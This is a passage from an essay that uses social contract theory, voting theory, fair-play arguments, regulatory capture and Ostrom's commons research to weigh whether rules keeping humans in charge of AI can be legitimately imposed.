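In practice, it is hard to say what counts as the same terms. When the National Hockey League required helmets in 1979, it exempted players who had already signed professional contracts, and the last player without a helmet played until 1997. The exemption made the rule easier to pass, but a new player who thought a helmet slowed him down could fairly complain. Similarly, a rule could require every lender to have a qualified person review each loan application its AI system refuses. A large bank could easily afford this, but it might ruin a small lender.

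Exempting some parties can even be the best outcome overall. In Schelling's example of vaccination, if almost everyone else has had the vaccine, the last few people gain little protection from it but still risk side effects, so it may be best not to vaccinate everyone. Someone then has to decide who is excused, and Schelling suggested letting people take turns, drawing lots or having those who benefit compensate the others. For AI, it would probably be simpler to exempt a kind of use than particular companies. For instance, a rule could let any company's software stop a train in an emergency without waiting for a person to approve it.

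Another limitation, which no change to the terms will remove, is that the argument justifies a rule only to the parties it binds. Schelling warned in a footnote that people who need discipline to reach their common goal may be racketeers enforcing silence or businesses organizing a monopoly, and that solving their problem is in their interest but not necessarily in ours. Four AI companies, for example, could agree to release fewer products, charge more for them, and fine any company that broke the agreement. All five premises might be true of that agreement, but it would need a separate justification to the companies' customers and anyone else who had to live with the result.

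### Could companies keep their word without a sword?

The need for force depends on the claim that a rational party will break its promise whenever it would gain from it. Hobbes didn't entirely accept this. He imagined a "Foole" who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him.

Hobbes replied that nobody can survive alone in a dangerous world, so everyone depends on allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to betray his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him, and it isn't reasonable to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. If breaking the agreement turns out well, that is luck. This is a good reply to someone who cheats openly, but it is less convincing when cheating is easy to hide, because a company may have good reason to expect its rivals not to notice.

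The Foole also raised a harder case, in which treachery makes a man so powerful that he no longer needs allies or fears enemies. Hobbes's example was the seizure of a throne. He answered that nobody can reasonably expect such a plan to succeed, and that a usurper who does succeed teaches others to try the same against him. A frontier developer might believe that a year of secret work on automated research would put it permanently ahead, in which case it would have little fear of being expelled from an agreement. Whether Hobbes's answer held would then depend on how likely the plan was to work.

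The philosopher David Gauthier thought that Hobbes gave up on trust too soon. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compared constrained maximizers with straightforward maximizers, who always do whatever serves them best at the time. Constrained maximizers keep fair agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, as long as they expect the other party to do the same. Gauthier argued that they can expect to do better if there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at telling the two kinds apart.

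An example shows how much depends on whether companies can tell who will keep an agreement. Suppose companies meet in pairs to make agreements. Each gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, that company gets 0 and the other gets 3. Half of the companies are breakers, and the other half are keepers, which honor an agreement only if they think the other company is a keeper too.

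If two keepers recognize each other 80% of the time and a breaker fools a keeper 20% of the time, keepers average 1.3 and breakers 1.2, so keepers do better. If breakers can fool keepers 40% of the time, keepers average 1.2 and breakers 1.4. In general, keepers do better only if the rate at which they recognize each other, divided by the rate at which breakers fool them, is more than 1 + 1/r, where r is the share of keepers. That ratio has to be more than 3 if half of the companies are keepers, and more than 11 if a tenth are.

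The first of Gauthier's two conditions is that everyone does worse under universal injustice than under universal justice. The second, as Koons (1994) described it, is that people are at least "translucent", meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of working out what type they are. Outsiders can read a company's records and question its staff, which makes companies more translucent than people in one way. But companies are less translucent in another way, because their character can change with their chief executive, owners or financial position. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even though its chief executive stayed the same.

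Gauthier's reasoning also has a gap. A person may benefit from being disposed to keep agreements, yet not benefit from keeping this one, now that the other side has done its part. Gauthier thought that the advantage of having the disposition made it rational to act on it. A critic can reply that being a little irrational is sometimes useful, but that this doesn't make the irrational act rational. For example, a man with a violent temper may get his way because people fear him, but he is still foolish to start a fight he will lose.

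Gauthier later came to believe, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, that the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken and should be replaced by one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Firms that were rational in this sense wouldn't get trapped in a race to automate, because they could all do better. But a regulator has to deal with managers who may still reason in the orthodox way, and one or two of them could be enough to restart the race.

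Gauthier's work is most useful for showing when force is unnecessary. A few companies that allow inspectors into one another's laboratories might be able to trust one another, as Hume's two neighbors can. If the inspections are good enough, the prospect of losing the others' cooperation may deter a company from breaking the agreement, as a fine would. Thousands of companies that know little about one another can't rely on this, so the case for penalties is much stronger for them.

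### Polecats and lions

Anyone powerful enough to make companies keep their agreements could also abuse that power. Hobbes accepted this risk. He wanted people to give all their power to one man or one assembly. He reasoned that this sovereign could not be bound by its own laws, because it could repeal any it disliked.

In *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), the philosopher John Locke thought it absurd that people would submit to an absolute ruler for protection from one another. This supposed that they would take care to protect themselves from polecats and foxes, but be "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke believed that people form governments so that nobody has to be judged by his own opponent. An absolute ruler judges all his own disputes, so his subjects have nobody to appeal to when he wrongs them. They are worse off than they would be without any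 government, because they have also lost the right to defend themselves.

An agency with the power to inspect every frontier developer and stop any training run would itself be dangerous. It could protect a favored company from competition or pass one company's secrets to another. A government could also require private companies to keep people in charge of their AI systems while its own police and army removed people from control of theirs.

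Leaving the companies to enforce the rule themselves wouldn't avoid the problem. Even Hobbes would have objected, because he argued that nobody is fit to judge his own case and that people shouldn't accept an arbitrator who stands to gain more if one side wins.

Locke's answer was to limit the ruler's power. Those who enforce the law must apply "settled standing rules", the same for everyone, and an injured person must be able to appeal to a judge. Locke also held that the people keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust. For a rule on AI, this could mean published standards, a court that can overturn the enforcing agency's decisions, and a legislature that can dismiss the agency's head. Mill offered a reason to give the rule an expiry date. He thought the law should be very wary of agreements that bind people forever, because people who make them are judging something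 they haven't yet experienced. This surely applies to AI, whose abilities may be different two years after a legislature votes.

Under these limits, a company that appeals against an order to stop training may be able to finish the training before the court decides, unless the order applies during the appeal. But if a mistaken order takes effect at once, an innocent company could lose months of work.

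Removing an enforcer also requires that people still have the means. Officials and soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out abusive orders, which gives even a powerful government reason to be cautious. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could make governments less dependent on such people. An agency that used AI for inspections and punishments would have few employees who could refuse, so a rule on human oversight should cover the enforcer too. This also follows from the requirement of equal terms.

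Locke's objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it means each party has to compare the race with restraint under a particular enforcer, including that enforcer's faults. A company could want everyone to slow down and still reasonably prefer the race to restraint under an agency that its main competitor controls.

### Agreement under pressure

Companies that sign an agreement to escape a race may seem to have little choice. If they sign only because the alternative is ruinous, their consent might be worth no more than a promise made at gunpoint.

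Hobbes would have said a promise made at gunpoint is binding too. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a prisoner who promises a ransom in exchange for his life has to pay it, and a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a strong one has to keep it. Even a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him. Each of them gets something in return for his promise, and Hobbes thought a promise made out of fear is binding if the person could lawfully have done what he promised without having promised it.

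Hobbes could hardly have held that fear invalidates a promise, because in his theory people create governments out of fear. But few people now would agree with him that a promise to pay a thief is binding, and modern courts don't enforce contracts that one side obtained by threats. A better reply would not imply that such promises are binding.

Pressure to accept a deal doesn't always come from the other party. In an English case decided in 1903, a sailing ship called the *Port Caledonia* was dragging toward another vessel in a storm. The master of a tug offered to help for £1,000 "or no rope", and the ship's master accepted. The court refused to enforce the price and awarded £200. The tug hadn't caused the storm, and even though the ship's master was desperate, it was entitled to a fair reward for its help, but not to whatever he would agree to pay.

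A race to automate is like the storm in that no single company caused it. Unlike the storm, though, the race comes from the companies themselves, each of which is under pressure because the others are racing. If they are all in much the same position and give up the same thing, none of them is extorting anything from the rest.

The objection is much stronger when some companies are ahead of others. Suppose the leading developer deliberately races ahead, then offers its rivals an agreement that freezes everyone's capabilities where they are. The rivals might sign to avoid falling even further behind, and the leader would then profit from a danger it helped create. A fairer agreement would ask the leader to give up some of its advantage, for example by waiting longer than the others before training its next model.

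A company that signs an agreement under pressure was already automating under pressure, and would continue to do so without the agreement. Mill wrote of the longer working day that when some people do something by choice, others soon have to do it from necessity. If pressure makes consent worthless, then the companies haven't freely chosen to race either, and their present behavior deserves no more respect than the agreement would.

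### Better off or freer

Hardin argued that mutual coercion can make people freer as well as better off. He wrote that people became more free when they agreed to pass laws against robbery.

Hobbes would have rejected this, because he defined liberty as the absence of external impediments and wrote that a person can't be bound by a law and also be free to do otherwise in the same matter. In his view, people give up some liberty under the law and get safety in return. Locke thought nearly the opposite, that law, properly understood, enlarges freedom, because nobody is free while others can do violence to him whenever they like.

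Mill's factory shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Before the law, a worker can stay for ten hours and earn $100, or leave after nine and either earn $90 or lose his job. After the law, he can leave after nine hours with $100, but can no longer sell the tenth. He has lost one option and gained another, so whether he is freer depends on which options count and for how much. The five premises don't settle that, because they describe only what the parties prefer. They do imply that the worker is better off by his own judgment, and if he would happily give up the tenth hour, he may not care whether he also counts as freer.

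Mill expected that some workers would rather work longer and earn more, and a law limiting hours would deny them both. A limit on automation would likewise be a loss for a company that wanted to automate regardless of what its rivals did.

The loss of freedom, however, probably matters less for a company than for a person, because a company's freedom is valuable only for what it does for people. Hardin wanted couples to give up decisions about their own families. Requiring a bank to employ someone who can stop its AI system takes away much less freedom. But if the rule also covered a programmer who wanted to let an AI agent run unsupervised on her own computer, she could reasonably ask for a better justification than the banks' agreement.

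## Whose agreement counts

A programmer who runs an AI agent on her own computer took no part in any agreement among the banks, so it can't oblige her to follow their rule. Hardin would have asked for a majority of the people affected to agree, but he didn't explain why a majority is enough or who counts as affected. For a rule on human oversight of AI, the relevant group could be the frontier developers, the citizens of one country, or everyone whose life AI might change.

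Philosophers and economists have proposed four main grounds for binding the members of such a group: all of them consented, most of them consented, they would have consented in fair conditions, or they benefit from others' obedience and so owe their own in return.

### Buying everyone's consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a parliament should vote on each tax together with the spending it pays for, and should pass the package only if almost everyone supports it. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost will leave everybody better off. If nobody can find one, the project is probably a bad idea. Wicksell settled for near-unanimity because requiring full unanimity would let one stubborn member block anything.

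In the earlier example, ten firms each gain 3 (in millions of dollars a year) by dropping human review, and each firm that drops it costs all ten firms 1 apiece. If one firm has better software and gains 15 instead, it ends up with 15 − 10 = 5 when everyone drops review. It would therefore veto a rule requiring review, which would leave it with zero. The other nine would each be 7 better off under the rule, or 63 in total. If together they pay the tenth firm 6 a year to accept the rule, all ten gain.

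But the tenth firm could refuse 6 and hold out for most of the 63. Its rivals would also have a reason to pretend they liked racing, in the hope of being paid too. And paying a company to stop doing something dangerous seems odd, like paying a neighbor not to light bonfires against the fence.

A handful of frontier developers might still reach such a bargain, but in a whole country somebody will always refuse, so a strict unanimity requirement prevents any rule from being adopted.

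Unanimity also favors whatever happens when people fail to agree, because a single holdout can preserve it. The holdout could be a developer blocking a limit, if companies may race until everyone consents to one, or a citizen blocking the race, if companies need consent from everyone they put at risk. Wicksell's test therefore can't help until somebody decides who needs whose permission. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, but nobody has asked the billions of people who would bear that risk for their consent.

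A pact among developers is mutually agreed upon only by the developers. Suppose they are deciding how long to test each new model before release, and each month of testing costs them $100 million in lost sales. The first month saves them $300 million in accident costs, the second $120 million and the third $50 million, so they would all agree to two months. If accidents cost the public ten times what they cost the companies, the third month would save the companies and the public $550 million in total, at a cost of $100 million. The public would then have good reason to want longer testing, even though every company could truthfully call the two-month pact voluntary and fair.

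### Losing a vote

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined what people would lose and save by relaxing Wicksell's rule. A person can expect to lose something from decisions that go against her, but she loses less as the required majority grows, and nothing if she has a veto. Reaching a decision also takes time and effort, and it takes more as the required majority grows. The increase is steep near unanimity, when each remaining voter can demand a lot in return for agreeing. The best voting rule minimizes the total of these expected losses and the time and effort of deciding. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect that this would usually be a simple majority.

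The ten firms in the original trap lose 7 each for every year that they go on racing, so slow bargaining is expensive. With invented figures for the rest, the choice might look like this:

| Votes needed | Expected loss from votes that go against a firm | Cost of bargaining | Total per firm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 5 | 0.6 (one month) | 5.6 |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 2.3 (four months) | 3.3 |
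| 10 of 10 | 0 | 14 (two years) | 14 |

Eight votes is the best requirement here. If losing a vote did twenty times as much harm, unanimity would be best, even with two years of bargaining. AI is an awkward case because a badly designed rule could ruin a company, which favors requiring a large majority, but the danger could grow during a long negotiation, which favors a small one.

Buchanan and Tullock also argued that people might all agree to a voting rule before they know which votes they will lose, so each later defeat would rest on a rule the loser had accepted. But frontier developers already know roughly who is ahead, so the leader has good reason to reject a voting rule that would let four trailing developers stop it from extending its lead.

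Citizens of a democracy have a reason to accept losing a vote even though they didn't choose their constitution unanimously. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the view of the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who bases democratic authority on institutions that treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. On this view, a programmer who votes against an oversight law and ignores it after losing treats her own judgment as worth more than her neighbors'. The argument applies whether or not she consented, but only if there was a real vote and the result can be reversed at the next election. A pact signed by five chief executives therefore couldn't rely on it.

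Majorities can still be unjust. If 60 people gain $10 each from a rule that costs 40 others $100 each, the rule passes, although it does $4,000 of damage for $600 of benefit. A national vote also leaves out foreigners, whom a catastrophe would harm just as badly. A vote of everyone affected would have to be worldwide, and India and China would have more than a third of the votes. No institution exists to hold such a vote, and the governments with the most data centers would probably refuse to accept the result.

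### Agreement that nobody gave

A philosopher can ask what people would agree to under fair conditions instead of counting votes. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents or religion. His later principle of legitimacy, which *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* quotes, allows political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected" to endorse, whether or not they have done so.

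The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, a developer has not agreed to a limit just because it would have accepted one two years ago, before it knew it would be in the lead.

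The case for helmets and shorter hours has the same limitation when it is applied to a company that hasn't agreed. It gives the company a reason to agree, but even an excellent reason doesn't mean the company has agreed.

Dworkin thought an imagined agreement could help show whether a rule is fair. The fairness then justifies the rule, and the agreement is only a way of testing for it. Similarly, a surgeon operating on an unconscious stranger considers what the patient would want because she can't ask. A frontier developer can be asked, so guessing at its consent is a poor substitute for asking. Hypothetical consent may be the only kind available from children and people not yet born, who make up a large part of "everyone affected".

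The method's result also depends on how the person imagining the choice treats risk. A citizen behind the veil doesn't know whether she will be a banker, a refused loan applicant or a clerk who has lost her job. Rawls thought people in this position would guard against the worst outcome, which suggests going slowly with AI. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome, so they might accept some danger in return for cheaper goods and better medicine.

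### Concerts, elves and potholes

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a ground for obligation that needs no consent, real or imagined. He argued that people who restrict their own freedom under shared rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play. *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding* quotes his test of a fair practice, roughly that no participant feels it takes advantage of anyone.

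Robert Nozick answered with a story about a public address system. Some neighbors use it to entertain the whole street, and they assign each resident one day a year to play records and tell stories. One resident has sometimes opened a window and enjoyed the program. After 138 days his turn comes, and Nozick thought it obvious that he could refuse. In Nozick's view, people can't oblige someone to contribute just by giving him a benefit and then demanding something in return.

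*How Reasons Make Law* (Ryu 2023) considers two replies. The first is that the entertainment may be too trivial to create a duty, even if it gives the neighbors some reason to help. The second is that perhaps only people who take an active part in a scheme owe anything to it, as football players, unlike spectators, owe their teammates hard practice. The philosopher A. John Simmons drew a similar distinction in 1979, arguing that fair play binds people who take a benefit willingly and think it worth the burden, but not those who merely receive it. He concluded that most citizens owe their governments little on this ground, because they could hardly avoid the benefits.

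But people can act unfairly without having chosen to accept a benefit. Kelsall (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*, imagined a man named John who lives on a private road full of potholes. He wants it repaired and would pay if he had to, but he refuses because he knows his neighbors will pay anyway. That seems unfair, even though John never agreed to the repairs and has to use the road. Refusing to pay would not seem unfair in the same way if enterprising elves cleaned a street overnight and billed the residents in the morning.

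Kelsall separated these cases using three conditions from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. First, the benefit must be worth its cost to the person who pays. Second, demanding payment in similar cases must not leave practically everyone worse off. This rules out the elves, since an economy full of unrequested bills would be a disaster. Third, there must be no legitimate moral objection to the scheme, such as that the neighbors underpaid the workmen. The philosopher George Klosko would add that the goods most likely to create a duty are those that practically everyone needs, whatever else they want. National defense is the usual example.

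A frontier developer that stays out of its rivals' safety agreement resembles John, since free riders in the ten-firm trap do better than the firms that hold back. On Simmons's view, a developer that merely enjoys the safer market owes nothing, though it might if it also used the members' shared test results. On Klosko's view, the obligation depends on what the rule protects. Practically everyone needs protection from an AI catastrophe, but protecting existing jobs is more like a matter of taste, because some people would rather have cheaper goods. Fair play therefore supports a rule for the most dangerous AI systems more strongly than it supports a rule to keep people employed.

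Citizens who never build AI can also have duties under such a rule, such as putting up with slower services. But the burdens have to be shared fairly. If a global rule made poor countries with few human doctors give up AI doctors, those countries would have a legitimate objection, and refusing to comply wouldn't make them free riders.

### People who don't want the road

Unlike John, who wanted the potholes filled, a dissenter does not prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing to automate, and so is more like a resident who hopes the road will crumble.

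Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has defended such a position. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a paper that opposes his views, quotes a talk he gave in Shanghai on the prospect that AI will succeed humanity. "We should embrace it and prepare for it," Sutton said, and he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. His opinion matters in practice because in 2026 he launched a company, Oak Lab, to build AI agents that keep learning from experience.

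*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas like Sutton's have gradually gained momentum. Some supporters firmly oppose any cruelty to people but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humans. As a more extreme example, the paper mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead.

For someone who welcomes AI successors, as Sutton does, a rule that keeps people in charge is plain coercion. He doesn't prefer the restraint, so the rule doesn't rescue him from a trap, and he isn't free riding on something he wants. The best justification is probably John Stuart Mill's in *On Liberty* (1859), that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others. A rule on human oversight would still let Sutton argue for succession and persuade others, and would stop him only from bringing it about for everyone else.

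He might reply that the rule imposes its supporters' preferences on him just as much. It does, but a legislature can repeal an oversight law if it proves mistaken, and people who have handed over power to AI may be unable to take it back. He might also expect wiser beings to behave better than people do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) responds that the arguments for objective moral truths are not strong enough "to stake the future of humanity on". Even if such truths exist, people disagree about which moral code is best, so they can't predict which one an AI would adopt.

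People at the AI companies also disagree about handing over power. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

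The distinction is sensible, but a government could hand over one task at a time until it had little left to govern. A deliberate handover would also need its own justification. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all citizens can follow, which is impossible if they can't understand the AI's reasoning. A majority vote wouldn't be enough either if it prevented the next majority from reversing it.

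The objection of patients waiting for new treatments is harder to answer than Sutton's, because they threaten nobody and delay could kill them. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a rule that postpones it by a year would lead to about 6 million deaths. The rule would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.75 points.

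A year of serious safety work could well achieve that, if the danger is anywhere near Amodei's estimate. A tenth year might not, because researchers would presumably solve the easier problems first and people would keep dying at the same rate. This is a good argument against an indefinite ban.

A woman with eighteen months to live gains almost nothing from a safer world in ten years' time. An oversight rule that delays a treatment for her sacrifices her interests to other people's, and no payment can make up for it. Governments already do this when they hold back medicines until trials are complete, though many let dying patients try an unproven drug. An oversight rule could make similar exceptions. It could allow a program that designs drugs but can't act outside the laboratory, since such a program may pose little of the danger that justifies the rule.

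### Bootleggers and Baptists

The opposite worry is that some people are too eager for the rule because it benefits them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually exists because an industry wanted it, and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. An industry that can use the power of the state will often do so to keep newcomers out.

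A few companies can win a rule that harms the public because they care a great deal about it and hardly anyone else notices it. Suppose a licensing law would bring one AI company $300 million in extra profit and cost 300 million consumers $2 each. The company would happily spend $50 million on lobbying. A consumer wouldn't give up an afternoon to save $2, even though consumers lose twice as much in total as the company gains.

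*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and they know much more than their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes that regulatory agencies consist of people with their own incentives, and that capture need not involve corruption. An official who needs to understand a new model will naturally ask the engineers who built it, and may come to see the problem as they do.

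The economist Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that the most successful campaigns for regulation often combine a moral cause with a commercial one. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they shut down legal competitors. The writer Willie Morris recalled that before one vote on legalizing liquor in Mississippi, where he grew up, a bootlegger's son drove around town with bumper stickers urging people to vote against it.

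Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei's company is among the leaders, and large companies can bear the cost of a rule more easily than start-ups can. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion will lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million will lose half.

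But profit and public benefit are compatible. A bootlegger's support for a law doesn't prove that the Baptists are wrong about drink. Companies that oppose regulation also have commercial reasons, so if self-interest discredits Amodei's support for a law, it equally discredits a rival's opposition to it. And much of the plan is aimed at the frontier developers themselves, who would bear costs that smaller companies wouldn't. The contents of a rule are better evidence than its supporters' motives:

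| Question about the rule | Suggests capture | Suggests public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Every developer, including those with harmless models | Anyone who builds a model above a stated level of danger |
| What does it restrict? | Prices, output or the number of competitors | The dangerous practice itself |
| How does a newcomer qualify? | By permission from a board on which its rivals sit | By meeting a published standard |
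| What does the leader give up? | Nothing, because the rule freezes everyone in place | Some of its lead |
| Who inspects? | People who hope to work for the companies next | People who must wait years before taking such a job |

Some of these choices have drawbacks. Exempting small developers protects competition, but it also exempts any small developer able to build something dangerous. Inspectors who have never worked in the industry are more independent, but they may miss things an insider would notice.

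Capture can also make a good rule useless after it has passed. In 2006 and 2007, managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration let Southwest Airlines fly 46 airplanes that were overdue for safety inspections, and ignored the inspectors who raised concerns. A congressional committee investigated after two inspectors contacted it. The inspection rule was good and gave newcomers no reason to complain, but the failure to enforce it put passengers at risk.

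### What people say when someone asks them

If a national majority is the right authority for a rule on AI, opinion polls are some evidence of what it would decide. The best recent comparison of countries is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was above the midpoint in every country. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and did not vary with political ideology.

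Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", because the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56% to 44%. This is a clear preference but hardly a consensus. In China the difference was too small to rule out chance.

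Preferences about who should be in charge were much weaker, with gaps about a quarter as large. Respondents in Britain, China, Germany and the United States favored government authority over company self-regulation. Brazilians leaned slightly toward the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people wanted governments to control AI in policing and warfare, but they didn't clearly prefer governments to companies for AI in the workplace. So the survey offers little evidence that the public is demanding government action against job automation.

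Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of the countries surveyed preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an international rule, because China and the United States matter most for frontier AI. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs also cared less about putting safety first than others did. Legislators and company executives mostly belong to that group, and may underestimate how cautious other people are.

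Americans seem uneasy about the speed of AI development in particular. AP-NORC, a polling center, titled an October 2026 report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But thinking AI is developing too fast doesn't mean supporting any particular way to slow it down.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

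*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's authors have posts at the institute. The paper describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023 and asked instead whether AI threatens humanity. The wording of the institute's question also makes the 64% figure unsurprising. Few people will say that they want something built before it is safe, and some might answer differently if the question mentioned patients who would die waiting.

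The *Statement* requires public support for ending the ban on superintelligence, but not for starting it. Under most voting rules, people who want to restrict a company have to win a majority, and the company carries on unless they do. The *Statement* reverses this burden by prohibiting superintelligence unless the people who want it win over the public. That is a reasonable burden to place on a company that would put everyone at risk, but it doesn't settle how the ban itself would become legitimate.

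The *Statement* also does not define "strong" or "public". If only a majority of Americans must agree, they could end the ban against the wishes of most of the world. Requiring a majority in every country would let a single country keep the ban in force forever, including for patients elsewhere.

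## What commons and experiments show about self-imposed rules

A group may have the right to adopt a rule and still be unable to keep it. Hobbes thought promises were worthless without force to back them, and Hardin doubted that herdsmen could save a shared pasture by restraining themselves. These are claims about how people behave, so researchers can test them. Most of the evidence comes from villages, irrigation canals and university laboratories, and it applies only partly to AI companies.

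### Neither private property nor state control

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) spent much of her career collecting this evidence. Economists who wrote about overused pastures and fisheries had usually recommended either dividing the resource into private property, so that each owner bears the losses from his own overuse, or putting a government in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had done neither and had still kept their land and water productive for centuries.

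The Swiss village of Törbel has a pasture much like the one Hardin imagined. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from each farmer's own hay meadows, so the hay he could grow limited how many cows he could graze on the shared pasture. A village official fined farmers who exceeded their quotas and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce the limit.

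In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2010) objected that theorists had treated people as unable to change their situation. The usual model of a trap is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does best by betraying the other. The trap works because the police keep the prisoners apart. Herdsmen can meet, talk and make new rules, though they do so in some places and not in others.

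But making a rule raises the same problem. Everyone benefits from a good rule, even those who didn't help make it, so each person would rather leave the meetings to somebody else. The same is true of watching for violations. Many groups have solved all three problems, even though the standard theory implies that people who can't solve the original one can't solve the other two either, as Ostrom (2000) pointed out in *Reformulating the Commons*.

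She explained that people compare what they would gain from a new rule with the costs of negotiating it, adjusting to it and enforcing it. In the ten-firm trap, each firm would gain $7 million a year from a rule that ends the race. If its share of these costs comes to $2 million a year, it should support the rule. If inspection alone would cost each firm $8 million a year, none should support it, even though the trap is real. Anything that makes violations cheaper to detect therefore makes an agreement more likely.

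### Thursdays at noon in Valencia

The farmland around Valencia, in Spain, depends on water from the River Turia. When water is scarce, a farmer who opens his gate out of turn saves his own crop by taking water a neighbor needs. The farmers have managed this temptation for centuries. Their Water Tribunal says it dates from the period of Muslim rule, although *Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2024) calls its origins murky.

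Eight main canals take water from the river. According to the Water Tribunal of Valencia's *History*, each canal is entitled to a number of shares out of 138, and each share is a proportion of the river's flow, not a fixed volume. In a drought, all the shares shrink together, so nobody has to renegotiate. The farmers on each canal elect a governing board and a president, called a syndic, who must farm his own land. Some of their written ordinances date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and are still in force. The tribunal converts the old fines into euros, according to the University of Valencia.

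A guard on each canal makes sure that water reaches every farm in turn and reports anyone who interferes with it. According to the Water Tribunal of Valencia's *Operation*, the guard summons the accused to the door of the cathedral at noon on the following Thursday, and the eight syndics hear the case there in public and without lawyers. The syndic of the farmer's own canal takes no part in the decision, and the syndics from the opposite bank of the river propose the verdict. A guilty farmer pays a penalty, costs and damages.

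The Valencian Water Tribunal's verdicts are final. Fairén Guillén, in *The Oral and Efficient Process before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal*, argued that the crop would be worthless by the time an appeal was over. He was a law professor and an honorary judge of the tribunal, so he was hardly neutral. An appeal against an order to stop training an AI system raises the same difficulty. The farmers can probably accept the risk of putting speed first, because a wrong verdict means only a fine and some repairs for one of them.

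The tribunal claims that people have always obeyed its rulings, so it has never needed the ordinary courts to enforce them. This self-praise is weak evidence, but one of the tribunal's stories is at least specific. When somebody reported a serving syndic, he took off his judge's smock, sat with the accused until the others reached a verdict, and then returned to his seat for the next item.

Valencia's farmers write their own rules, watch one another and judge violations, but they have the backing of a state. King James I gave them the right to impose their customary penalties in 1250, and Spanish law still recognizes the tribunal. A farmer who refused to accept its authority would be defying Spain as well as his neighbors, and the state could, if needed, supply the force that Hobbes thought agreements required.

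### Eight design principles

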